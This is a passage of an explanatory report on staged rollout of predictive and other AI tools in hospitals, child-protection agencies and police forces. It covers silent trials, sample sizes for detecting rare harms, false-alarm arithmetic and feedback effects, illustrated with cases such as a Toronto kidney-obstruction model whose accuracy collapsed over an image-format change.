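# Phased Adoption of AI in Healthcare, Child Welfare and Policing: What Trial Stages Reveal Before Full Rollout

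## Stages of adoption and the harms they are meant to catch

Phased adoption means introducing an algorithmic tool into a service in steps, so that its faults show up while few people depend on it. Hospitals, child-protection agencies and police forces all do this, with very different degrees of rigour. Many of their tools are predictive risk models, which use statistics to score a person or a case by the chance of some future event. Others compare images or draft text. Such tools are now common, at least in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used some form of AI in 2025, and that about 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

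### Typical decisions in the three services

On a hospital ward, software uses the pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results in a patient's electronic record to calculate the chance that the patient will soon deteriorate. If that chance passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or do nothing. If the software misses a patient who is deteriorating, that patient may die. Each false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time, and frequent false alarms make staff less willing to respond.

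In child protection, the typical decision starts with a telephone call reporting that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. A call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", the report. A mistake can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has given its screeners a predictive risk model, which the county's Department of Human Services describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as the first of its kind in child welfare decisions. The tool uses linked government records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The software defaults to "screen in" for the highest-risk reports and to "screen out" when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research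 on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Police forces use algorithms to help decide where to patrol and whom to stop. A crime-prediction program divides a city into small squares and ranks them by predicted number of crimes, and a commander sends patrols to the highest-ranked squares. A face-matching system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and shows any likely match to an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A bad patrol forecast harms a whole neighbourhood rather than the one person affected by a bad match.

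The services also differ in how soon and how fully they learn what happened. Ward staff know within days whether a patient got worse. A child-protection agency finds out much more about the families it investigates than about those it screens out, and police mostly count crimes that someone reported or an officer saw.

### From past records to full rollout

The usual sequence of stages comes from medicine. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) modelled five phases for AI tools on drug trials, from early development through trials to surveillance after launch. It also noted that, unlike a drug, an AI tool affects a patient through the person who reads its output, so nobody can assess the tool apart from its users.

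Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, found no commonly agreed names for the stages, although existing lists are similar. A typical recent list, in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), starts with tests on past records from one site, followed by tests on records from other places and periods, silent evaluation, early clinical use, a randomised trial and surveillance.

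| Stage | What happens | Who sees the output | Who can be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Developers score closed cases and compare the scores with known outcomes | Developers | Nobody through a decision, though a data leak could harm the people in the records |
| Silent trial | The tool scores live cases as they come in | Evaluators | Nobody through a wrong score, but people whom the tool rightly flags get no help from it |
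| Live pilot | A few workers use the tool on real cases | Those workers | The people whose cases they handle |
| Randomised access or stepped-wedge trial | Chance decides who gets the tool, or when each site gets it | Workers who have the tool | People on the tool's side of the comparison if it does harm; people on the other side if it helps |
| Full rollout | The whole service uses the tool routinely | All the workers concerned | Everyone the service deals with, including groups too small to show up in a trial |

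A silent trial, which many hospitals call shadow mode, hides the tool's output from the people making decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a trial can test beyond accuracy: data security, the choice of risk thresholds, the fit with daily work, and fairness among local patients. Evaluators can also count the alerts staff would have received, but they cannot learn how staff would have responded.

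A live pilot is a limited real use in which the tool's output can affect decisions. DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers this stage. It asks evaluators to study the users as well as the patients, since an experienced doctor and a novice may respond differently to the same alert. It treats a comparison group as optional. The experts who drafted it disagreed about whether developers may change a tool during a study, but they saw a case for careful changes at this early stage, before a larger trial in which the tool should stay the same.

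To find out whether the tool improves anything, evaluators need a comparison. In a randomised access trial, they randomly assign which cases or workers get the tool. They often assign whole clusters, such as a hospital or all of one clinician's patients, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts on one patient may treat the next patient differently even without an alert. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, but in random order. For example, twelve hospitals might start without it and two switch over each month. In most months, evaluators can compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting, so they are less likely to mistake a change such as the end of the flu season for an effect of the tool. Many services use a staggered rollout, which looks similar, but managers choose the order. Keen or well-staffed sites then tend to go first, which may explain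 any difference between early and late sites.

A trial may have gates between stages, which are conditions set in advance that the tool must meet before it moves on. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) recommends scaling the stages to the possible consequences and to how easily staff can reverse a mistake. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, argue that for many uses, having a human review each output may remain the right arrangement permanently, so the stages need not end in automation.

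Many tools skip stages. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357, and only three had a patient outcome such as death or serious illness as their main measure. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search relied on links to trial registrations in the regulator's summaries and would have missed trials that those summaries leave out. But even if several times as many devices had registered trials, most would still have none.

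### Scores, thresholds and alerts

Two measures of accuracy come up at nearly every stage. One is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if you randomly pick one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, a ward model with an AUC of 0.80 has an 80% chance of giving the first patient the higher score. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

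Nurses get alerts rather than pairs of patients, so what matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of a tool's alerts that are correct. This depends on the threshold at which the tool sends an alert. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, give a worked example of the kind they show to clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It covers 930 hypothetical cases over ten months, of which 205 turn out positive. At a threshold of 0.192, the model sends 494 alerts, of which 154 are correct, a positive predictive value of 31%. It catches 75% of the positive cases, a share called sensitivity. At a threshold of 0.586, it sends only 72 alerts, of which 39 are correct, so the positive predictive value rises to 54% but sensitivity falls to 19%.

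Both sets of figures come from the same model, with the same AUC. Which set is better depends on what each alert triggers. If each alert about a patient at high risk of dying calls in a scarce palliative-care specialist, the hospital may prefer about seven alerts a month. If the patient's own team reviews each alert first, the hospital might be able to handle 49.

### Five kinds of harm

A tool can do harm in ways that have little to do with its AUC. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed research on medical AI after development and found only eighteen studies that met their criteria. They describe problems ranging from changes in the incoming data to alert burden and poor fit with how staff work. Such problems can be sorted into five kinds, illustrated here with invented examples.

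Model error is a wrong score from software that works as its makers intended. For example, a distance runner with a resting pulse of 45 comes into hospital with a serious infection that has raised her pulse to 90. Because 90 is normal for most adults, the model gives her a low score and no alert goes out.

In a technical integration failure, the model may be sound, but the systems around it feed it the wrong data or deliver its output to the wrong place. For example, when a county merges two databases, two mothers with the same name can end up under one identifier, and the call screener then sees a score based partly on the other woman's history. Some of these faults are hard to spot from past records. Yan and colleagues point out that a vital sign often has two times attached to it, the time a nurse measured it and the time the value entered the record. A test that uses the time of measurement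 gives the model information it would not yet have on a live ward, which makes the model look better than it is.

Bad human response covers the mistakes people make when acting on a tool's output. Automation bias means accepting the output despite other available evidence that it is wrong. For example, an officer might stop a man because a camera has matched him to a wanted person, even though he is plainly twenty years older than the face in the watchlist photograph. Alert fatigue is the opposite mistake, where staff ignore alerts because too many are unhelpful.

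This kind of harm is hard to measure because close agreement between staff and a tool may reflect either sensible reliance or overreliance, as Poursoltan and colleagues note. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. They cite a study of AI systems that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies with human reviewers came from human error. An early figure from Allegheny County is similarly ambiguous. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff went along with 61% of the reports that the tool marked for automatic screening in, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff did not simply obey the tool, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the 39% they overrode were the right ones.

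Good average results can conceal unequal effects between groups. For example, if residents of one district call the police about noisy teenagers far more often than residents of another, a prediction program may rank the first district higher, and its teenagers may then receive more stops and fines for the same behaviour. Evaluators have to break results down by group to find such a pattern, and often they do not or cannot. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) reports that among US hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 70.7% checked most or all of their models for accuracy, but only 56.9% did so for bias. The Toronto hospital can compare its models' results by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, but not by race or ethnicity, because its records do not include them.

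Some effects take months or years to appear. The best known is loss of skill. Suppose a child welfare screening tool fails for two days, four years after it was introduced. Call screeners who joined after its introduction have never judged a report without a score, and they refer nearly every report for investigation because they do not trust themselves to leave one alone. A model's accuracy can also drift gradually as patients, records and treatment habits change.

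These kinds of harm overlap. A wrong score on a hospital ward usually hurts a patient only if a nurse also relies on it, and a merged database may do the most damage to families with the longest government records.

### What counts as catching a harm

Three questions show what a trial stage contributed. Did anyone find a harm? At which stage? And did the finding change the rollout?

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants that had an AUC of 0.90 before its silent trial and 0.50, no better than chance, during it. The team traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was obstructed, and to a change of image format. They corrected the model and ran another silent trial, in which its AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.91.

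The third question, whether a pilot's findings can change the rollout, is the easiest to forget. The people running a pilot may find a serious fault and document it carefully, and the service may still go ahead on the date it had already announced. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) proposes that staged adoption include an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop, with the evidence for expansion specified beforehand. Without such a decision point, and someone with the authority to enforce it, a trial may reveal a fault without protecting anyone from it.

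A stage often finds no harm. The tool may be safe, or the test may have been too weak to detect a harm, and a summary of results would look the same either way. Some tests cannot detect a given harm at all. In the chest X-ray evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), the hospital hid the tool's output from its radiologists, which removed the risk of automation bias during the study but also made it impossible to observe. Similarly, a three-month pilot is too short to reveal loss of skill.

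Other tests could in principle detect the harm but probably will not. Vasey and colleagues warn that small clinical studies usually have too few patients and users for firm conclusions about whether a tool works. Such studies will most likely miss a harm that affects one case in several thousand. The choice of measure matters as much as the size of the study. Of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health as their main measure. A trial of that kind can have good results even if patients do no better, or do worse.

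The more likely a study was to detect a harm, the more weight its finding of no harm deserves. Suppose two hospitals buy the same ward alert and both report no problems. One ran it silently for four weeks. The other compared deaths, transfers to intensive care and nurses' response times on forty wards for two years, broken down by patients' age and language. The second hospital's report is good evidence about patient safety, while the first's is hardly any. If the alert had been faulty, the second hospital would also have been far more likely to report problems, and a careless reader would then have concluded that the first hospital had the safer tool.

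## What a trial stage can detect: sample size, false alarms and feedback

Before a trial begins, evaluators can work out how many cases they need for a good chance of seeing a rare harm.

### The chance of seeing a rare harm

Suppose a tool harms a proportion p of the people whose cases it handles. Each case then has a 1 − p chance of passing without harm. If the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

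If a harm occurs in 1 case in 500, a pilot with 300 cases has a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of finishing without a single instance of it. The pilot would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of at least one instance.

| Cases in the stage | Chance of seeing a 1-in-50 harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-5,000 harm | Highest plausible rate if no harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
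| 100 | 87% | 18% | 2% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 45% | 6% | 1% |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 0.03% |

The last column comes from the rule of three. If no events occur in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which n cases would have only a 5% chance of producing no events, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 2.996/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. After 300 cases with no events, the true rate could still be 1 in 100, five times the rate in the example above. After 100 such cases, the size of one audit of a language-model assistant in Kenya, it could still be 3%.

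Drug regulators have built these limits into their rules. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for at least 100 patients who have taken the drug for a year, because if none of them has a serious reaction, regulators can be reasonably sure that the one-year rate is no higher than 3%. Regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in all, and they do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

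The formula is optimistic because it assumes that somebody recognises the harm when it happens. If reviewers recognise only half of the cases, a 1-in-500 harm is as hard to find as a 1-in-1,000 harm, and the 300-case pilot's chance of finding it drops from 45% to 26%. The formula also assumes that each harm has time to appear, so a large n does not help a short pilot detect a slow harm such as loss of skill.

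### From seeing a harm to blaming the tool

A single case can sometimes show that the tool was at fault. If a merged database has given a mother another woman's score, an investigator can trace the mistake through the records without statistics. An unexpected death on a ward is harder to attribute to the tool, because some patients also die unexpectedly in hospitals without one.

Suppose that 1% of patients die unexpectedly without an AI tool, and that the tool adds one death per 500 patients, raising the rate to 1.2%. In a 300-patient pilot, the team should expect 3 deaths without the tool and 3.6 with it. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends calculating how often the background rate alone would produce the number of cases observed. In this example, the background rate alone would produce five or more deaths in about 18%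 of pilots. The team would have to see seven deaths, more than twice the expected number, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Detecting the extra deaths reliably takes a comparison group and far more patients. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 43,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. That is about 85,000 patients in total, whereas 1,500 would probably include at least one such death. If the rate without the tool were only 1 in 500, the same added harm would double it to 2 in 500, and the trial would still need nearly 12,000 patients per arm.

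Safety researchers plan for this problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them developed liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected some liver problems in these patients whatever painkiller they took, so they added comparison groups.

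Some evaluators have concluded that they cannot afford to measure harm directly. *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems* planned a study of hospital prescribing software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in avoidable injuries from medication, the study would have needed 16,556 cases, or 71,988 for a 20% fall. Someone would have had to observe the care or read the notes in each case, so the protocol describes an adequate study as impossible or "ruinously expensive". Prescribing errors are much more common, at about 5%, and the budget would have covered a study large enough to detect a 30% fall in those. The large samples needed to measure harm probably explain part of the preference for stand-in measures in trials of AI devices.

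For the same reason, a trial that finds a benefit may provide little evidence about safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) points out that most drug trials have enough patients to test whether the drug works, but not enough to test for harms. The paper also describes a limit of the rule of three. If 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each and none has liver failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure is normally much rarer than that, the drug could multiply the risk several times and the trial could still record no cases.

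### Clusters and small groups

These sample sizes assume that every case adds fresh information. Patients on the same ward share nurses, equipment and local habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and the hundredth patient from one ward adds less than the first patient from another. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if patients in a cluster are no more alike than patients from different clusters, and 1 if everyone in a cluster has the same outcome. With m patients in each cluster, a trial needs more patients by a factor called the design effect:

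design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children*, a cluster-randomised trial in general practices, assumed a ρ of 0.03 and 750 children per practice. The design effect is then 1 + 749 × 0.03, or about 23.5. The plan called for 155 practices per arm, which makes some 116,000 children, but they carry only about as much information as 5,000 independent children. (The trial also allowed for practices of unequal size, which raises the number further, and stepped-wedge trials need a more elaborate model because each site's results also change over time.)

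Adding patients at the same sites soon adds little to a trial's strength. With a ρ of 0.03, a practice can't count for more than 1/0.03, or about 33, independent children, however many it has. Adding sites usually helps more.

The number of sites also limits which harms a pilot can encounter. Suppose a fault occurs only with one version of the records software, which one hospital in ten uses. A pilot in a single randomly chosen hospital has a 10% chance of encountering the fault, whether the pilot covers 300 patients or 30,000. The detection formula still works if n is the number of hospitals instead of patients. Three hospitals give a 27% chance, and reaching a 95% chance requires 29.

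Harms that fall on a small group are the hardest to detect because only a fraction of the sample belongs to that group. Suppose 5% of patients speak a language that a tool handles badly, and the tool harms 1 in 100 of those patients. A 300-patient pilot would include about 15 of them and have a 14% chance of detecting the harm. For a 95% chance, the pilot would need about 300 of them, or about 6,000 patients overall. Hammad and colleagues note that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, but gives very weak reassurance with so few people. Even if none of the 15 patients were harmed, that result would be compatible with a true harm rate of 18%.

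This harm is hard to see in the overall figures because it adds only one case per 2,000 patients. Evaluators therefore have to compare the tool's effect in the small group with its effect in everyone else. If outcomes vary about equally in both groups, detecting a difference between the two effects takes about 21 times as many patients as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole population. Checking many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if the tool has none. Naming the most worrying groups in advance reduces this risk, but it doesn't help detect harm to groups that nobody thought of.

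### Why most alerts can be wrong

Some harms are common enough for a small trial to find, and false alarms are the best example. Consider a ward tool that flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity). Its specificity, the share of the other patients that it correctly leaves alone, is 90%. Now suppose that 2% of patients deteriorate. Among 10,000 patients:

- 200 will deteriorate, and the tool flags 160 of them;
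- 9,800 will not, and the tool flags 980 of them.

Staff receive 1,140 alerts, of which 160 are correct. The positive predictive value is 14%, with about six false alarms for every correct alert. The tool wrongly flags only one healthy patient in ten, but healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1.

A test on past records can hide this. Developers often build a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and in such a set 89% of the same tool's alerts would be correct. When the tool moves to a real ward, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC can all stay the same even though a much smaller share of the alerts nurses receive is correct.

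When the event is rare, specificity affects positive predictive value much more than sensitivity does. Raising the ward tool's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would lift its positive predictive value only from 14% to 17%, while raising its specificity from 90% to 99% would lift it to 62%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through a more extreme case, a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Even if the test gives only one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, just 4.9% of positive results are correct.

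Running a test of this kind on 13,000 healthy people could not confirm that it is good enough. Even if it gave no false positives, the rule of three would allow a true false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of positive results would be correct. Police face-matching systems have the same problem because few passers-by are on a watchlist. If a camera scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the list, and wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the others, officers will get about 100 false matches and at most ten correct ones.

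Small trials are much better at measuring false alarms than missed cases. In a 300-patient silent trial, the ward tool would produce about 29 false alarms, enough for a fair estimate of the burden on staff. But only about six patients would deteriorate. If the tool caught five of them, its measured sensitivity would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to nearly 100%. With this evidence, a hospital could reasonably reject a tool for its false alarms, but it could not conclude that the tool rarely misses anyone. A tool can also have both faults. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool then used by hundreds of American hospitals, which missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

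### Accurate predictions that make things worse

Even a model with few false alarms and few missed cases may not help anyone. Staff may already know which patients are in danger, or have no effective treatment to offer. Worse, a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

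Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

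The example has no figures, so suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing against the slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% among patients with fast-growing ones.

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
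| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| All 200 patients | 120 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would call the rollout a success. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. These shares were 70 of 120 and 50 of 80 before the change, and both are 70 of 100 afterwards. The model separates the groups better because the hospital's change caused more deaths among patients with the lower score, who were already more likely to die.

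It is still unclear how common this is in practice, because the proof covers a deliberately simple setting in which patients fall into two groups and the hospital treated either everyone or no one before the model arrived. In simulations of that setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming unusually strong treatment effects, and some of those cases had AUC gains of more than 0.1. The danger is clearest where a service uses a model to take help away from people with poor prospects. The researchers cite a real example in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. Most ward alerts direct extra attention to people at high risk, which is a safer use as long as the extra attention helps them.

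Calibration, another standard check, compares predicted risks with observed rates. In the radiotherapy example it would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a hospital cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the tool is harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no group's outcomes. A model that was well calibrated beforehand will therefore become miscalibrated if it changes outcomes, whether for better or worse.

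Retraining the model on recent cases, the obvious fix, can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may by then have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

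A self-fulfilling prediction can stop people from learning from an outcome even when it doesn't change that outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even if it affects only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the death is not evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving such outcomes less weight when retraining a model, which would weaken the feedback loop but leave less data to learn from.

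### Useful alerts that look wrong

If a nurse responds to a correct alert and prevents the emergency, the record shows an alert with no emergency after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

If staff prevent half of the 160 deteriorations that the ward tool correctly predicts among its 10,000 patients, the hospital records 80 deteriorations after an alert and 40 without one. The tool's apparent positive predictive value falls from 14% to 7%, and its apparent sensitivity from 80% to 67%. The tool looks worse because staff acted on its alerts and prevented 80 deteriorations. If they had prevented all 160, both figures would have been zero.

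In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect by simulating a tool whose real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a tool that was saving lives.

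Apparent accuracy can also fall because the tool is getting worse or the mix of patients has changed. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often staff act on the alerts. If they usually do, the fall may mean that they are preventing the outcomes the tool predicted. If they mostly ignore the alerts, prevention is a poor explanation. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much treatment reduces the risk and using that estimate to correct the accuracy figures. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it depends on knowing every important reason why some patients are treated and others are not, which nobody can verify from the records.

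A silent trial avoids both kinds of feedback because a hidden score cannot change anyone's treatment. Its accuracy figures are therefore easier to interpret than those collected after staff start to see the scores. But Poursoltan and colleagues stress that these figures cannot show whether acting on the scores helps. To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes.

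After the launch, evaluators can also measure accuracy without the output influencing care by continuing to hide it for some randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the tool, because patients without it may get worse care. The objection is weaker during a randomised trial, when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. Evaluators can then run the software silently in the comparison group, measure its accuracy there, and compare outcomes between the groups to judge whether it helps.

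## Silent trials: running the tool on live cases without showing its output

A silent trial is usually the first stage in which a tool runs on a service's live data, with its delays, gaps and format changes. Accuracy often falls at this point. Since nobody has acted on the scores, the team can look for the cause before a wrong score harms anyone.

### How a silent trial works

The procedure has five steps:

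1. Engineers connect the tool to the records it would use in service.
2. The tool scores each new case at the moment when staff would need the score, and the software stores the prediction where they cannot see it.
3. Evaluators wait until they know how each case turned out.
4. They compare the predictions with the outcomes, using the threshold planned for live use.
5. The team repairs the tool and repeats the trial, moves on to the next stage, or drops the tool.

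A silent trial works best as a rehearsal for live use. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) tested a model at the University Hospital of Zurich that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan. The model scored appointments three to five working days ahead because staff would phone patients at that point once the tool was in use. The trial also tested the whole process, from extracting the data to delivering the predictions.

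The third step can take days or years, and sometimes no record holds the answer. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system in Boston that searches clinical notes for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that cause immune reactions in up to 40% of patients. Hospital databases often don't list these reactions, so people had to read the notes. A cancer specialist and a research assistant both read the first 102 and agreed closely. The assistant read the other 782 alone, so the answers used to judge the system are mostly one person's reading.

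### A model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. In many infants it goes away without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have a more invasive test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model in *The silent trial*, whose AUC fell sharply when it first ran on live cases, predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. The aim is for fewer infants to need these tests and for those who need an operation to have it sooner.

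The team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto developed the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a random fifth of these scans, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the same images and kept the results hidden. This first silent trial covered 523 scans from 150 children, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

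Two of the three suspected causes mattered little. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But when the researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUC rose only to 0.51.

The researchers then checked the image files, because the new images looked different from the old ones even after the same cropping and adjustment. The training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without the information on age and side. The paper lists all three differences as causes, but its experiments point almost entirely to the file format. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, and the model had apparently come to depend on those alterations.

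The 0.85 came from the same scans the team had used to find the fault, so it was weak evidence that the repair would work on new ones. The team therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 children. The AUC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them.

Even the repaired model raises many false alarms. In the second trial, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 54%. With 75 obstructed kidneys among the 711 scans, these rates imply about 73 correct flags and 290 false ones, a positive predictive value of 20%. The team had chosen a threshold that favours sensitivity because a missed obstruction can do serious damage. But if doctors ordered invasive tests for every flag, they would test four unobstructed kidneys for every obstructed one.

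The file format fault was a technical integration failure. More tests on the original archive could not have exposed it, because every image there was a JPEG. A live pilot probably would have exposed it, since doctors would soon notice a tool that flags every kidney, but by then some infants might already have had an unnecessary catheter.

### Smaller falls in newer trials

Newer silent trials have recorded smaller drops in performance, which are harder to interpret. In Zurich, McMahon and colleagues trained their model on appointments from 2015 to 2021, of which 16.6% were missed or cancelled with less than two days' notice. The model's AUC was 0.65 on past appointments held back from training and 0.61 in the silent trial, which covered 5,882 appointments over 13 months from February 2022. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost about a quarter of its already small advantage over guessing.

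Part of the cause was a change in the hospital's appointments. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of the training data to 5% during the trial. A record that gave no reason for the scan was one of the model's strongest predictors of a no-show. About 14% of appointments had such a record between 2015 and 2019, but by 2023 only 5–6% did.

Gallifant and colleagues measured their system with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most events and raises few false alarms. On 263 past notes, it scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In the silent trial, which covered 884 notes between May and July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for earlier ones. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable because the later ones also cover the cause given in the notes and how certain the writer was. The system's severity grades matched the human reading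 in only 62% of notes. The researchers attribute the fall to notes that clinicians wrote years later, on different templates and about a wider range of cases.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in hospital for more than three days. It was right for 88% of past patients and 78% of the 1,052 live admissions between January and June 2024. The error rate therefore rose from 12% to 22%, although the paper calls the live results consistent with the earlier ones.

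| Tool | Silent trial | Result on past cases | Result on hidden live cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney obstruction, Toronto | 523 scans, 2020 | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.50; 0.85 on the same scans after repair |
| Missed MRI appointments, Zurich | 5,882 appointments, 2022–23 | AUC 0.65 | AUC 0.61 |
| Length of stay, London | 1,052 admissions, 2024 | 88% correct | 78% correct |
| Side effects of cancer drugs, Boston | 884 notes, 2025 | F1 0.92 | F1 0.72–0.79, on a broader measure |

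The four trials show how much room a team has to interpret a moderate fall in accuracy, though they are too few to show how often accuracy falls or by how much. Whether 78% is good enough depends on what the hospital would do with the prediction. Getting 22 in 100 children wrong may be acceptable if the prediction only helps managers plan beds, but may not be if it determines whether a family books a week off work. With a gate, the team has to decide what is good enough before it knows the result. In Zurich, the researchers went ahead with the model after its AUC had dropped, and the paper mentions no retraining in between.

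### What evaluators usually check

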